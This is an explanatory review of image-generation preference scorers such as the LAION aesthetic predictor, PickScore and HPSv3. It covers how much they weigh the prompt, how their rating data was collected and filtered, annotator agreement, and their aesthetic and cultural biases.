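On HPDv2, the LAION predictor beat CLIP by almost 12 points and even beat ImageReward, which sees the prompt and scored 74.0%. HPDv2 contains real photographs and images from generators of very unequal quality, from early systems with obvious distortions to DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. When one picture is plainly worse made than the other, general image quality is often enough to predict which one people prefer.

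Pick-a-Pic shows the opposite order, with the LAION predictor at chance level. Its users judged images for prompts they had written themselves, and they knew what they wanted. The images also came from a few fairly similar generators, so they probably differed less in general quality. How much the prompt counts evidently depends on who is choosing and which images they compare.

The image-only score also ranks whole generators surprisingly well. Ma and colleagues compared several scorers' rankings of generators with a human ranking. The LAION predictor's rank correlation was 0.76, almost the same as ImageReward's 0.77, while CLIP's was only 0.30. PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 did better, at 0.81, 0.87 and 0.94. To get a rough order of these generators, a developer could have discarded the prompts and used the LAION predictor instead of ImageReward with little loss of accuracy.

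The scorers may still reflect the raters accurately, because people may themselves give the prompt little weight. For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images on six separate qualities and overall. The overall judgment correlated closely with aesthetics, style, anatomy, artifacts and correct composition, but only weakly with whether the picture contained the requested objects. Current generators usually include the main objects, so there may have been too few failures for this quality to matter.

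Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, describe a "human–prompt gap", for example when people favour photorealism over strict compliance with the prompt. Wu and colleagues built some of this preference into HPSv2's data by telling annotators to rank an attractive image above a badly distorted one that fitted the prompt better. A scorer trained on such choices learns to give little weight to how well an image matches its prompt.

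PickScore uses the prompt to some extent. In Kirstain and colleagues' best-of-n test, its pick had a higher CLIP matching score than the LAION predictor's pick in 90.5% of cases. The researchers also noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than CLIP did, and that these sometimes followed the prompt less faithfully.

### Asking for an unpolished picture

In ordinary test pairs, the image that fits the prompt better is often also the better-looking one, so a scorer can choose correctly by looks alone. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) created prompts that put fit and looks in conflict. They had Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, rewrite 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The new prompts described images with qualities that people usually regard as faults, such as poor lighting,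 clashing colours, blur or a gloomy mood.

Ten image generators then produced two pictures for each caption, one from the original and one from the rewritten prompt. Each scorer received both pictures together with the rewritten prompt. Qwen3-VL judged which picture fitted that prompt better, and its choice counted as the right answer.

In one example, the prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture with little background detail. HPSv3 scored the picture that matched this description 0.17 and a polished one 11.56. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the matching picture about a one in 90,000 chance of being preferred.

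The overall accuracies were as follows. A random choice would get 50%.

| Model | Trained on human preferences between images | Picked the fitting picture |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | no | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | no | 91.3% |
| PickScore | yes | 85.1% |
| HPS | yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | yes | 38.1% |

HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2, did little better than a coin toss, and HPSv3 did clearly worse. CLIP-L and BLIP-L were right more than 90% of the time, so models of this kind can recognize the requests. Every scorer trained on preferences did worse than these two. HPSv3, which best predicts ordinary human choices, came last despite its larger backbone and its ability to process whole sentences.

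PickScore may have done so much better than HPSv2.1 partly because the two were trained on different kinds of prompts, though this is a guess. PickScore was trained on prompts as users wrote them, which often described the finish they wanted, such as "film grain" or "high quality". For HPSv2's data, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove words about resolution, sharpness, light and image quality from the user-written prompts, because such words were often contradictory and confused annotators. A scorer trained on the cleaned prompts would have few examples in which one user wanted grain and another did not. It could still learn which finish people like on average, and that would go into the prompt-free term.

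In a more controlled test, the researchers used Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to create pictures of happy people and then change their expressions to anger, fear or sadness while leaving the rest of the picture alone. They gave each scorer a prompt describing the negative emotion and checked whether it rated the edited version above the happy one.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
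| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt specified an angry face, HPSv3 scored the happy one higher about four times in five. The two pictures were meant to be otherwise the same, so differences in general image quality are less likely to explain this result than the main test's.

Real photographs gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues searched the AVA collection for photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects. They used language models to narrow the results to 2,928 photographs and write two captions for each, one that mentioned the effect and one that left it out. An image generator made a clean picture from the second caption, and HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the generated picture against the first.

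On average, HPSv3 scored the clean but wrong picture 5.9 points higher, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs imitating the flaws of analogue film and about 8 for intentional blur. HPSv3's training data included real photographs, so unfamiliarity with photographs in general doesn't explain the gap well. But the test compares a real photograph with a generated picture, so some of the gap could reflect a preference for generated images.

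HPSv3 also gave low scores to paintings. About 10,000 real artworks averaged 5.86, lower than the averages for most current image generators, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* received 5.23. To check whether the subjects were too hard to recognize, the researchers used BLIP to score how well the paintings matched their captions. The average was 0.996 with the right captions and 0.086 with shuffled ones.

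Generators trained on such scores can become worse at following these requests. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux Dev, trained further to raise its HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. When plain captions were rewritten to ask for an unpolished picture, HPSv3's rating fell by 3.2 points for Flux Dev's output but only 1.1 points for DanceFlux's. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's picture from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its picture from the plain caption did. DanceFlux could still produce happy faces on request but usually failed to produce angry ones.

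### How far the evidence goes

The same language model produced both the prompts and the labels in the main test. If it misjudged what a phrase such as "harsh lighting" should look like, the prompt and the label could share the error. Guo and colleagues compared its judgments with people's and found strong agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They also ran GPT-5-Chat on the pairs, and its choices matched the labels 85.3% of the time. They counted its ties as votes for the polished picture, which probably lowered the figure.

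PickScore's 85.1% is almost the same as GPT-5-Chat's result, so there is little reason to call it a failure. Small differences near the top of the table may reflect the labels more than the models. HPSv3's 38.1% is too low for the labels to explain. The emotion test avoids this problem because the edit, rather than a language model's opinion, determines the right answer.

The researchers removed ties, pairs in which the judge found that both pictures fitted the prompt equally well. Any scorer that reads the prompt should do better on the clearer cases that remain than it would in normal use. The accuracies for CLIP and BLIP are therefore likely to be optimistic, and the poor results of HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 are more striking because these cases were easier.

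The test is also one-sided. The published accuracies and F1 scores together imply that the unpolished picture was the right answer nearly every time. F1 is a related measure that leaves out correct choices of the polished picture. A scorer that ignored the prompt would have had accuracy close to zero if it favored polished pictures and very high accuracy if it favored rough ones. HPSv3's result lies between these extremes, so the prompt probably had some influence on its scores. The experiment measures whether that influence can overcome a strong general preference, which is a harder test than whether the prompt affects the scores at all.

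Guo and colleagues say that the behaviour "should not be interpreted as a technical failure". In their view, the scorers work as their developers intended, by finding images that people in general like, and the mistake is to impose that standard on someone who has asked for something else. This fairly describes the training objective, but it is less convincing as an account of how developers present these scorers. A preference scorer takes the prompt as input, and its developers report how well it reflects the match between image and text. Ma and colleagues' annotators were also supposed to consider that match.

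The study also does not show which picture the users would have preferred, because the labels record which one fitted the prompt better. Somebody who asks for a blurred, badly lit photograph presumably wants one, but some people might choose the cleaner picture after seeing both. A scorer that predicted such choices would be accurate in the sense its developers intended, but it would fail as a check on whether the generator had followed instructions.

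PickScore uses the same formula as HPSv2.1 and was trained on pairs that share a prompt, yet it usually picked the requested picture. The derivation above therefore shows only that training on such pairs allows a scorer to neglect the matching term. How much it does so depends on the data.

### Word order and relations

Requests for blur or sadness are fairly easy for CLIP because a few words identify them. Other prompts depend on how the words relate to each other. "A dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" contain the same words, and a scorer built on CLIP can tell them apart only if their text embeddings differ. If δ(t) is nearly the same for both, any given image gets nearly the same score under either prompt, no matter how heavily the matching term is weighted.

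Winoground is the standard test of this. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that CLIP-like models do only slightly better than chance on Winoground and also have problems with negation.

More recent measurements show that standard CLIP still has this weakness, mainly for spatial relations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) changed one colour or spatial-relation word in a caption and tested how well a simple classifier could recover the new word from CLIP's text embedding, with a plain count of the caption's words as the baseline. CLIP's embedding kept 94% of the baseline's signal for colours but only 19% for spatial relations. The figure for relations rose to 52% when the caption was only the edited sentence, so long prompts appear to make the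 problem worse.

The study also swapped the two things in a relation while keeping all the words. A classifier then told the captions apart only 57.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some of that margin may come from one version being more plausible than the other. For example, dogs chase men more often than men chase dogs.

Further training can reduce the weakness. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) retrained CLIP with more attention to how concepts combine and improved its results by 21.9% on a test of word order and 14.4% on a test of relations. PickScore and HPSv2 don't benefit, because their developers fine-tuned earlier CLIP models. Someone would have to train a new scorer on the improved CLIP, and preference training could then undo some of the improvement, as it did with Qwen3-2B's handling of spatial relations.

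## Whose ratings the scorers learned from and how noisy they are

A scorer's training data affects how much its scores depend on the prompt, as well as its other tendencies. Most of the pictures used to train the LAION predictor came from an online photo contest, and a few dozen AI enthusiasts supplied most of the ratings for the rest. Taylor and colleagues reconstructed this history from LAION's announcement, several code and data repositories, and an unlisted YouTube video in which Schuhmann explained how he built the predictor.

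### The LAION predictor's three training sets

The largest set, Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), contains 255,530 photographs. In 2012, computer-vision researchers copied them from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where photographers enter themed contests and members vote on the entries. Each photograph has about 210 votes.

Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) is a 2022 dataset of pictures that volunteers in online AI-art communities generated and rated from 1 to 10 using a chat bot. The SAC page by EleutherAI, an open AI research group, lists over 238,000 pictures and over 176,000 ratings. Taylor and colleagues count 146,372 pictures, presumably those with at least one rating, with an average of 1.2 ratings each. The 50 most active of the 294 raters gave 87.4% of the ratings, an average of about 3,000 each. According to SAC's documentation, most participants were AI developers and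 enthusiasts, probably living in the United States and Europe, and their taste would lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

LAION made the third set, LAION-Logos, to help the predictor judge images that contain text. Eighteen volunteers rated 26,730 images from LAION-5B, with an average of 1.48 ratings per image. The set has one sentence of documentation, and Taylor and colleagues could locate it only after finding Schuhmann's video on LAION's chat server.

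Schuhmann included each dataset in the training data once, which he said worked best to his "subjective taste". Every picture therefore had the same weight, regardless of how many people had rated it. AVA supplied 60% of the pictures and, calculated from these figures, 99.6% of the ratings. The other 40% of the pictures have only about 216,000 ratings in total, and at most 68 people gave about 90% of those.

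In *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky called the three sets limited and announced a plan to collect more ratings through a crowdsourced network. They put the existing total at around 400,000 image-rating pairs, a total that counts an AVA photograph with 210 votes as a single pair.

### Ratings that mean different things

Schuhmann presented the predictor's score as an estimate of how much people like an image. The AVA voters instead judged each photograph as an entry in a contest with a theme, such as skyscapes, so their votes are comparable only within a contest. According to Taylor and colleagues, AVA's creators found that photographs in contests about negative emotions such as fear tended to get lower scores. A model trained on the raw scores may learn to mark down gloomy pictures, including those that voters considered good entries for a gloomy theme.

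Mixing the sets can also create preferences that no rater expressed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contest voters gave an average of 5.5 and the AI-art volunteers an average of 5.0 because the volunteers were stricter. CLIP can easily distinguish photographs from the generated pictures of 2022, so the head would learn to score photographs about half a point higher, although nobody had compared the two. SAC and AVA had almost entirely different raters, who are unlikely to have used the scale in the same way.

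Averaging loses information too. A photograph that everyone rates 5 has the same mean as one that half the voters rate 2 and the other half rate 8, so the predictor learns the same target for both. The AVA dataset keeps the full distribution of votes, and "AVA: A Large-Scale Database for Aesthetic Visual Analysis" reports that the photographs with the most disagreement tended to be unconventional, for example because of an innovative technique. The LAION predictor learned only from the means, so a developer who uses it to keep images above 6.5 will tend to discard pictures that many people love and many others dislike, along with pictures that nobody cares about.

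### How large the noise is

If individual ratings of a picture have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n independent ratings has a typical error of

standard error = σ / √n

The table assumes σ = 1.5 points, a plausible value for a scale from 1 to 10. For SAC and LAION-Logos it uses n = 1, because the median picture in each set has one rating.

| Training set | Share of pictures | Ratings of a typical picture | Typical error |
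|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 60% | 210 | 0.1 |
| SAC | 34% | 1 | 1.5 |
| LAION-Logos | 6% | 1 | 1.5 |

An error of 1.5 points is large compared with the gaps between the cut-offs that developers use (5, 6 and 6.5). If the public would rate one picture 6 on average and another 5, the first is practically certain to score higher when each has 210 ratings. With one rating each, it scores higher only about 68% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors.

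Random noise in the ratings can't explain much of what is wrong with the LAION predictor's scores, because a regression pools information across pictures. The predictor's head has only 769 effective parameters. In an ordinary linear regression with p parameters and N pictures, random rating errors of typical size σ add an error of about σ√(p/N) to the predictions. For the 173,102 pictures in SAC and LAION-Logos, that is 1.5 × √(769/173,102), or about 0.1 points.

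The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful when 50 people supply most of the ratings. If those people share a liking for fantasy art, they all rate fantasy pictures too high, and the regression attributes the higher ratings to the pictures rather than to the raters' taste.

### How the preference datasets were made

Preference scorers avoid the problem of rating scales because they learn from people's choices between two pictures rather than from numerical ratings. Those choices still depend on who makes them and what they are asked to look for.

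Kirstain and colleagues collected Pick-a-Pic through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The version used to train PickScore has 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users. Mannering and colleagues report that users were told to click the image they personally preferred. Kirstain and colleagues banned people who judged unreasonably fast, but they did not try to make users agree, and each user was the only judge of their own pictures. The comparisons overlap a good deal, because a winning image stays on screen and some prompts recur many times. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples came from prompts that occurred more than 50 times. In training, Kirstain and colleagues gave less weight to each example from a frequently repeated prompt.

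For ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a professional annotation company, rejecting candidates whose test answers agreed too little with those of the researchers and other annotators. For each prompt, the annotators rated four to nine Stable Diffusion images on fidelity, on how well they matched the prompt, and overall. They also flagged problems such as malformed bodies, then ranked the images. This produced 136,892 comparisons from 8,878 prompts. Under the annotation guidelines, fidelity and harmlessness usually mattered more than matching the prompt, but an image that clearly matched better could still win if it was only slightly worse in those respects.

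For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues employed 50 annotators and 7 checkers, none of them specially trained in art. A single annotator ranked each of the training set's 107,515 groups of four images. Each ranking yields six comparisons, 645,090 in all, so the data contains far fewer independent judgments than comparisons. Ten annotators separately ranked each of the test set's 400 larger groups.

Wu and colleagues' guidelines told annotators to put appeal before match to the prompt when one picture was badly distorted, and to read the prompt carefully when two pictures appealed to them about equally. This makes the prompt something of a tie-breaker. The guidelines also warn that machine translation could garble names in the prompts, so the annotators evidently worked from translations. A translation error affects their judgment of how well a picture matches the prompt, but not how well they can see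 its colours and sharpness.

| Dataset | Who chose | What they were to look for | Judges per training comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | people using the app | personal preference | 1 |
| ImageRewardDB | screened annotators | fidelity and harmlessness usually first | 1, plus an inspector |
| HPDv2 | paid annotators | appeal and match, with appeal first if the other picture is badly distorted | 1 |
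| HPDv3, new comparisons | screened annotators | detail, artistry, aesthetics and match | 9 to 19 |

### How often people agree

Xu and colleagues found that two annotators chose the same image in 65.3% of comparisons, measured on 778 ImageRewardDB pairs. Wu and colleagues, who made HPDv2, report that two annotators agreed 78.1% of the time on that dataset. Ma and colleagues give HPDv2 an average "convergence" of only 59.9%, compared with 76.5% for their own HPDv3. The two HPDv2 figures can't be the same measurement of the same pairs. Wu and colleagues' figure is easier to interpret and should be the one compared with ImageRewardDB's 65.3%.

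Even those two rates depend as much on the pictures as on the annotators. In HPDv2, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from GLIDE, a weak early generator, and the other from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Agreement fell to 65.2% when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. ImageRewardDB, which contains only Stable Diffusion images, has almost the same agreement rate, so the gap between 65% and 78% may have little to do with the quality of the annotators.

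An agreement rate can be converted into an estimate of how often a single label goes against the majority. If each person picks the more popular image with probability p, two people agree with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)²

The 65.3% agreement between annotators in ImageRewardDB implies that a single annotator picks the majority's choice about 78% of the time. For HPDv2, where agreement is 78.1%, the figure is about 87%. Both estimates are slightly too high because the formula treats all pairs as equally hard. The HPDv2 estimate is close to the measured value, as Wu and colleagues found that one annotator matched the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. In ImageRewardDB, at least one label in five probably goes against what most annotators would have chosen.

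Combining several people's votes removes much of this noise. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a single annotator agreed with a researcher 65.3% of the time, and the annotators' majority vote agreed 73.4% of the time. Two researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time, so the majority vote predicted a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher did. The margins of error are wide, however. A single annotator also reportedly agreed with the annotators' majority only 53.9% of the time, less often than with another single annotator. Agreement with the majority should normally be higher, so this number probably comes from a different way of counting.

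### Random noise and shared taste

Disagreement has at least two sources. People click carelessly, misread prompts and change their minds, and they also like different things. A rating can be written as

r = q + c + ε

where q is how much the intended audience would like the picture, c is how much more this group of raters likes it than that audience would, and ε is everything particular to one rating. The typical error of a mean is then √(c² + σ²/n). With c = 0.5 and σ = 1.5, one rating has an error of 1.58 points and 210 ratings have an error of 0.51. A million ratings from the same group would still leave 0.5.

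Random noise in the ratings makes a scorer less certain, which pulls its predictions towards the middle. It also favours cues that are common and easy to detect. Suppose raters choose the more vivid picture in 60% of the pairs that differ in colour, and the picture with intact hands in 60% of the pairs that differ in that respect. Telling either preference apart from chance with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes about 100 such pairs. If every pair differs in colour but only one in 50 differs in the state of the hands, the effect of colour becomes clear after about 100 comparisons and the effect of hands after about 5,000.

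The large datasets contain more than 5,000 comparisons, so noise alone wouldn't prevent a scorer from learning about hands. But the scorer's backbone represents the state of the hands poorly, and training is short. PickScore and HPSv2 each trained for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons, a total of 512,000, which is less than one pass through either training set. A rare, faint cue therefore leads to few corrections, and contradictory labels cancel some of them.

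A taste that raters share gives the scorer a clear, consistent signal rather than noise, but that signal differs from what other people want. In Mannering and colleagues' user study, for example, people tended to rank attractive faces higher even when asked about image fidelity, though less strongly than when asked about aesthetic preference. Adding more raters of the same kind would only measure that tendency more precisely.

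Ma and colleagues showed how much the choice of dataset matters by training the HPSv3 design on one older dataset at a time and testing each version on all the test sets. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each version predicted correctly.

| Trained on | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
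| HPDv2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% |

Each version did best on the test set that matched its training data, and the largest advantage was 6.2 points, on Pick-a-Pic. All versions used the same backbone, so the differences come from the data. Some of these differences surely reflect the raters and their instructions, but the prompts and image generators also varied. Xu and colleagues' test set is also skewed, because they took it from the annotators who agreed most with the researchers.

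Disagreement within a dataset can come from noise or from differing taste, and it is hard to tell how much comes from each without asking the same person about the same pair twice, or at least knowing who made each choice. Wu and colleagues did not record who made each choice in HPDv2, and they acknowledge in its documentation that noise and taste are usually hard to separate.

### HPSv3's agreement filter

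Ma and colleagues removed most of the disagreement from HPSv3's training data. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images. To qualify, annotators had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 of these pairs. Between 9 and 19 qualified annotators then judged each new pair, and only pairs with a confidence score above 95% were used for training. (Ma and colleagues give the threshold as 90% elsewhere.) The score isn't the share of annotators who agreed, since in one published example 8 of 9 agreed and the confidence was 0.98.

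Only about 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs had to pass the 95% test. Another 250,000 come from HPDv2, where a model trained on hand-picked examples chose which pairs to keep. The remaining 620,000 come from Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB and the choices of Midjourney users.

There are good reasons to filter. If one annotator misreads the prompt or clicks the wrong picture, at least eight others can outvote the mistake. Such mistakes are likely when people work fast. In two examples that Ma and colleagues published, annotators took 9.6 and 5.7 seconds on average, and the fastest took about one second, which is hardly enough time to read a prompt and compare two images. A scorer meant to rank generators for the general public should also rely on judgments that most people share, and HPSv3's rankings of generators do match people's rankings better than those of earlier scorers. But HPSv3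 also has a better backbone and newer images, so its success doesn't show that the filter helped.

Filtering also takes many judgments. At nine or more votes each, the 652,000 pairs required at least 5.9 million, not counting those on rejected pairs. The same annotators could have labelled several million more pairs once each. Each label would have been noisier, but a model averages over pairs much as a mean averages over raters, so it isn't obvious that repeated votes were the better use of their time.

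Guo and colleagues make the more serious objection that the filter discards disagreement, "which is precisely where unconventional and anti-aesthetic preferences would appear". They add that the pool was already narrow, as 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. The entrance test narrows it further. Someone guessing at random has a 0.6% chance of getting the 16 of 20 right answers needed to pass, so the test excludes almost everyone who doesn't try. But a careful person whose taste matches the accepted answers 70% of the time has only a 24% chance of passing.

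In a simplified version of the filter, ten people judge each pair, and it keeps a pair only if at least nine agree.

| Share of people who prefer the more popular image | Chance that the pair survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 95% | 91% |

People split 70 to 30 on some pairs, perhaps because 30% of them like film grain. If one random person labels each of these pairs, 30% of the labels record the minority's choice. After the filter, only about one in 1,000 of the remaining labels does.

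The filter also hides how strongly raters preferred one image over the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.4 and a 95% preference to a difference of 2.9. With the close pairs removed and a definite winner in every other pair, training pushes the scores of the remaining images far apart and gets little evidence about which images should score similarly. HPSv3 estimates uncertainty to handle inconsistent labels, but the filter removes many of the pairs where that estimate would have been useful.

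The filter on HPSv3's training pairs may be one reason why HPSv3 so often prefers a polished picture to the one the prompt asked for. The filter keeps pairs on which annotators mostly agree, as they will when the same image looks better and fits the prompt better. When one image looks better and the other fits the prompt, annotators will split and the pair is likely to drop out. Those pairs would teach a scorer how to weigh the prompt against appearance. This is an inference from how the filter works, and HPSv3 differs from the other scorers in too many ways to blame the filter with any confidence.

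If 12 of 19 people prefer an image, a developer can train the scorer to predict a preference of 63% instead of discarding the pair or treating the image as the clear winner. Kirstain and colleagues do something similar with ties. The scorer would then learn how divided people are, but it would still have to give the majority's favourite the higher score. To serve the other seven, the developer needs to know who is asking. Pick-a-Pic makes this possible because it groups choices by anonymous user, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the records of the dataset's 631 most active users to fit a separate reward for each person.

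## Which colours, styles and compositions score highly

Most of the ratings used to train the LAION predictor came from a photo contest, and its scores for well-known art are consistent with that. Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on two art collections and found that Edouard Cortès, a French painter of street scenes, got some of the highest scores and Pablo Picasso much lower ones. They also compared the captions of web images it scored above and below 6.5. For preference scorers, much of the evidence on colour and style comes from generators trained with them, which makes it harder to interpret.

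### The Metropolitan Museum

The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York publishes images of its public-domain works, which span 5,000 years. Of the 249,351 images that Taylor and colleagues scored, only 177, about one in 1,400, scored 6.5 or higher. They show 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs and four other works. Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige, two printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of these works.

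The table shows nine of the museum's 19 departments, with shares calculated from the published counts.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Number at 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21.1% | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 3.9% | 49 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% | 13 |
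| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates western art above most non-western art, with Japanese art as an exception. They add that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may partly explain this, and the department figures support that explanation better. European Sculpture and Decorative Arts, which holds mostly objects, had only 12 images at 6 or above. At that rate we would expect about two among the 6,191 images from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, so finding none is weak evidence of a separate bias against those cultures. Islamic Art had 15 such images, a higher rate than the European objects. Greek and Roman Art, which is central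 to the western tradition, had the lowest median score of any department.

The effect on a filtered dataset is the same whatever the cause. A developer who selected only images scoring 6 or more would keep one in five of those from European Paintings, at most 0.2% of those from another department, and none from the last department in the table.

### Painters, genres and styles

WikiArt is an online encyclopedia of art. The version that Taylor and colleagues scored has 81,444 works, labelled by genre (what a work shows) and style (how the artist made it look). Most are by western artists active between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s.

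| Group | Works | Median score | Number at 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 |
| Nude paintings | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.22 | 0 |
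| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that reached 6.5. No abstract painting reached even 6.

Two painters, Cortès and Blanchard, account for much of the cityscapes' lead. Both painted city streets, and together they have 376 works that scored 6.5 or more, about one in six of all the works in the collection that scored that high. If WikiArt labels nearly all their works as cityscapes, only 3.9% of the other cityscapes reached 6.5, compared with 11.7% of all cityscapes and 3.8% of landscapes. The predictor may therefore respond more to something particular in these two painters' work than to cityscapes in general.

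### Is it a measure of photorealism?

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism" than of aesthetic quality. This fits the predictor's photograph-heavy training data and the low scores of abstract, cubist and pop art, but it fits several of the researchers' own results poorly.

Many of the museum's images are catalogue photographs of vases, armour, coins and other objects. The departments that consist mainly of objects have some of the lowest scores, even though these images are entirely photorealistic. The Photographs department also has a lower median than European Paintings, which may be partly because old photographs are often faded or monochrome. A third of the museum's top images are Japanese woodblock prints, which use outlines and flat areas of colour.

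The WikiArt styles don't show a clear preference for realism either. Impressionist works have a median score of 5.89, while Realist and Romantic works both have 5.87, even though Impressionism's loose brushstrokes look much less like a photograph than Realist painting does. Dalí, known for dreamlike scenes with a precise, traditional finish, has a lower median than Picasso, though drawings may pull Dalí's median down.

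In general, the predictor gives high scores to recognizable scenes and people that fill the frame. Taylor and colleagues also looked at a random sample of images from all three datasets. Of the 27 that scored 6.5 or more, 11 showed landscapes or nature, 9 showed cities and 7 showed people. Of the 40 below 5.5, half showed inanimate objects and 7 were abstract.

Even this description may attribute an effect of style to the subject, or the reverse. As Taylor and colleagues point out, realist, romantic and impressionist painters often chose portraits, landscapes and cityscapes. Medium also varies with subject and style, because a museum's image of a landscape shows a painting or print, while its image of a helmet shows an object on a plain background. The published audit shows which existing images would pass a filter, but not which of their properties raised the score. To separate these effects,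 someone could generate the same street and the same vase as a photograph, an oil painting, a woodcut and a cubist picture, then compare the scores.

### Captions of web images

To study the predictor's effect on training data, Taylor and colleagues used LAION's published subset of images scoring at least 4.5. They checked whether words for various groups of people were more or less common in captions of images scoring 6.5 or more. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

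PMI = log [ P(word | score ≥ 6.5) / P(word) ]

It is positive if a word is more common among the high-scoring images than in the whole dataset, negative if the word is less common, and zero if it is equally common.

The term for women had the highest PMI of all the identity terms tested and appeared in the most captions of high-scoring images (15,706). Captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than chance to belong to high-scoring images. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians did better than words for Jews and Muslims, and words for Asian and African people did better than words for Latin American, Caucasian and European people.

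Some of these comparisons rest on very few images. Among the high-scoring captions, 20 mention lesbians, 9 mention transgender people, 2 mention bisexual people and none use "non-binary". The search terms for white and Latin American people have the same PMI, −0.95, but the first matched 9,617 high-scoring captions and the second only 26.

The search for "white" matches the plain word, so it also counts captions about a white dress or a white wall. Captions also leave out what their writers take for granted. A caption such as "Anna at the beach" may go with a picture of a woman without matching any term. Taylor and colleagues note that people seldom describe someone as white or European, so the low figures for those words don't show that the predictor marks down pictures of white people.

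The words may also appear with different kinds of picture. If pictures whose captions mention women are more often portraits, and pictures whose captions mention men are more often news photographs or photographs of clothing for sale, the PMI would differ even if gender had no effect on the predictor's scores. The analysis describes how filtering changes a dataset's captions, which matters for anyone training a generator on it, but it cannot separate the effect of the person from that of the lighting, pose and setting.

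The source websites also changed. The 25 most common sources supplied 36% of the full dataset and 52% of the high-scoring part. Shops, stock-image sites and web hosts dominated the top 25 for the full dataset. Nearly half of the top 25 for the high-scoring part were new, mostly sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px.

### Red, purple and overexposed

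The best-known claims about the preference scorers concern tints. Shen and colleagues, who developed the SRPO training method, write that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposed areas. They mention these in their introduction as examples of known biases that generators exploit during training. They give no measurements, such as how each score changes when a set of pictures is tinted.

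A tint in the images from a generator trained to raise a scorer's scores is indirect evidence about the scorer. Red may raise the score by itself, or training may have increased something else that contains red, such as sunset light. The result can also depend on the generator, since adding red to a bluish picture may affect the score differently from adding it to one that is already warm.

Some measurements suggest that PickScore has a colour problem. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, on several scorers in turn. They tested the results with GenEval, which automatically checks whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for. The score for showing an object in the requested colour fell from 0.80 to 0.74 after training on PickScore, but was 0.81 after HPSv2 and 0.80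 after ImageReward. The score for giving each of two objects its own colour fell from 0.55 to 0.48 with PickScore and rose slightly with the other two. A purple cast could cause such errors, but so could any other distortion of colour.

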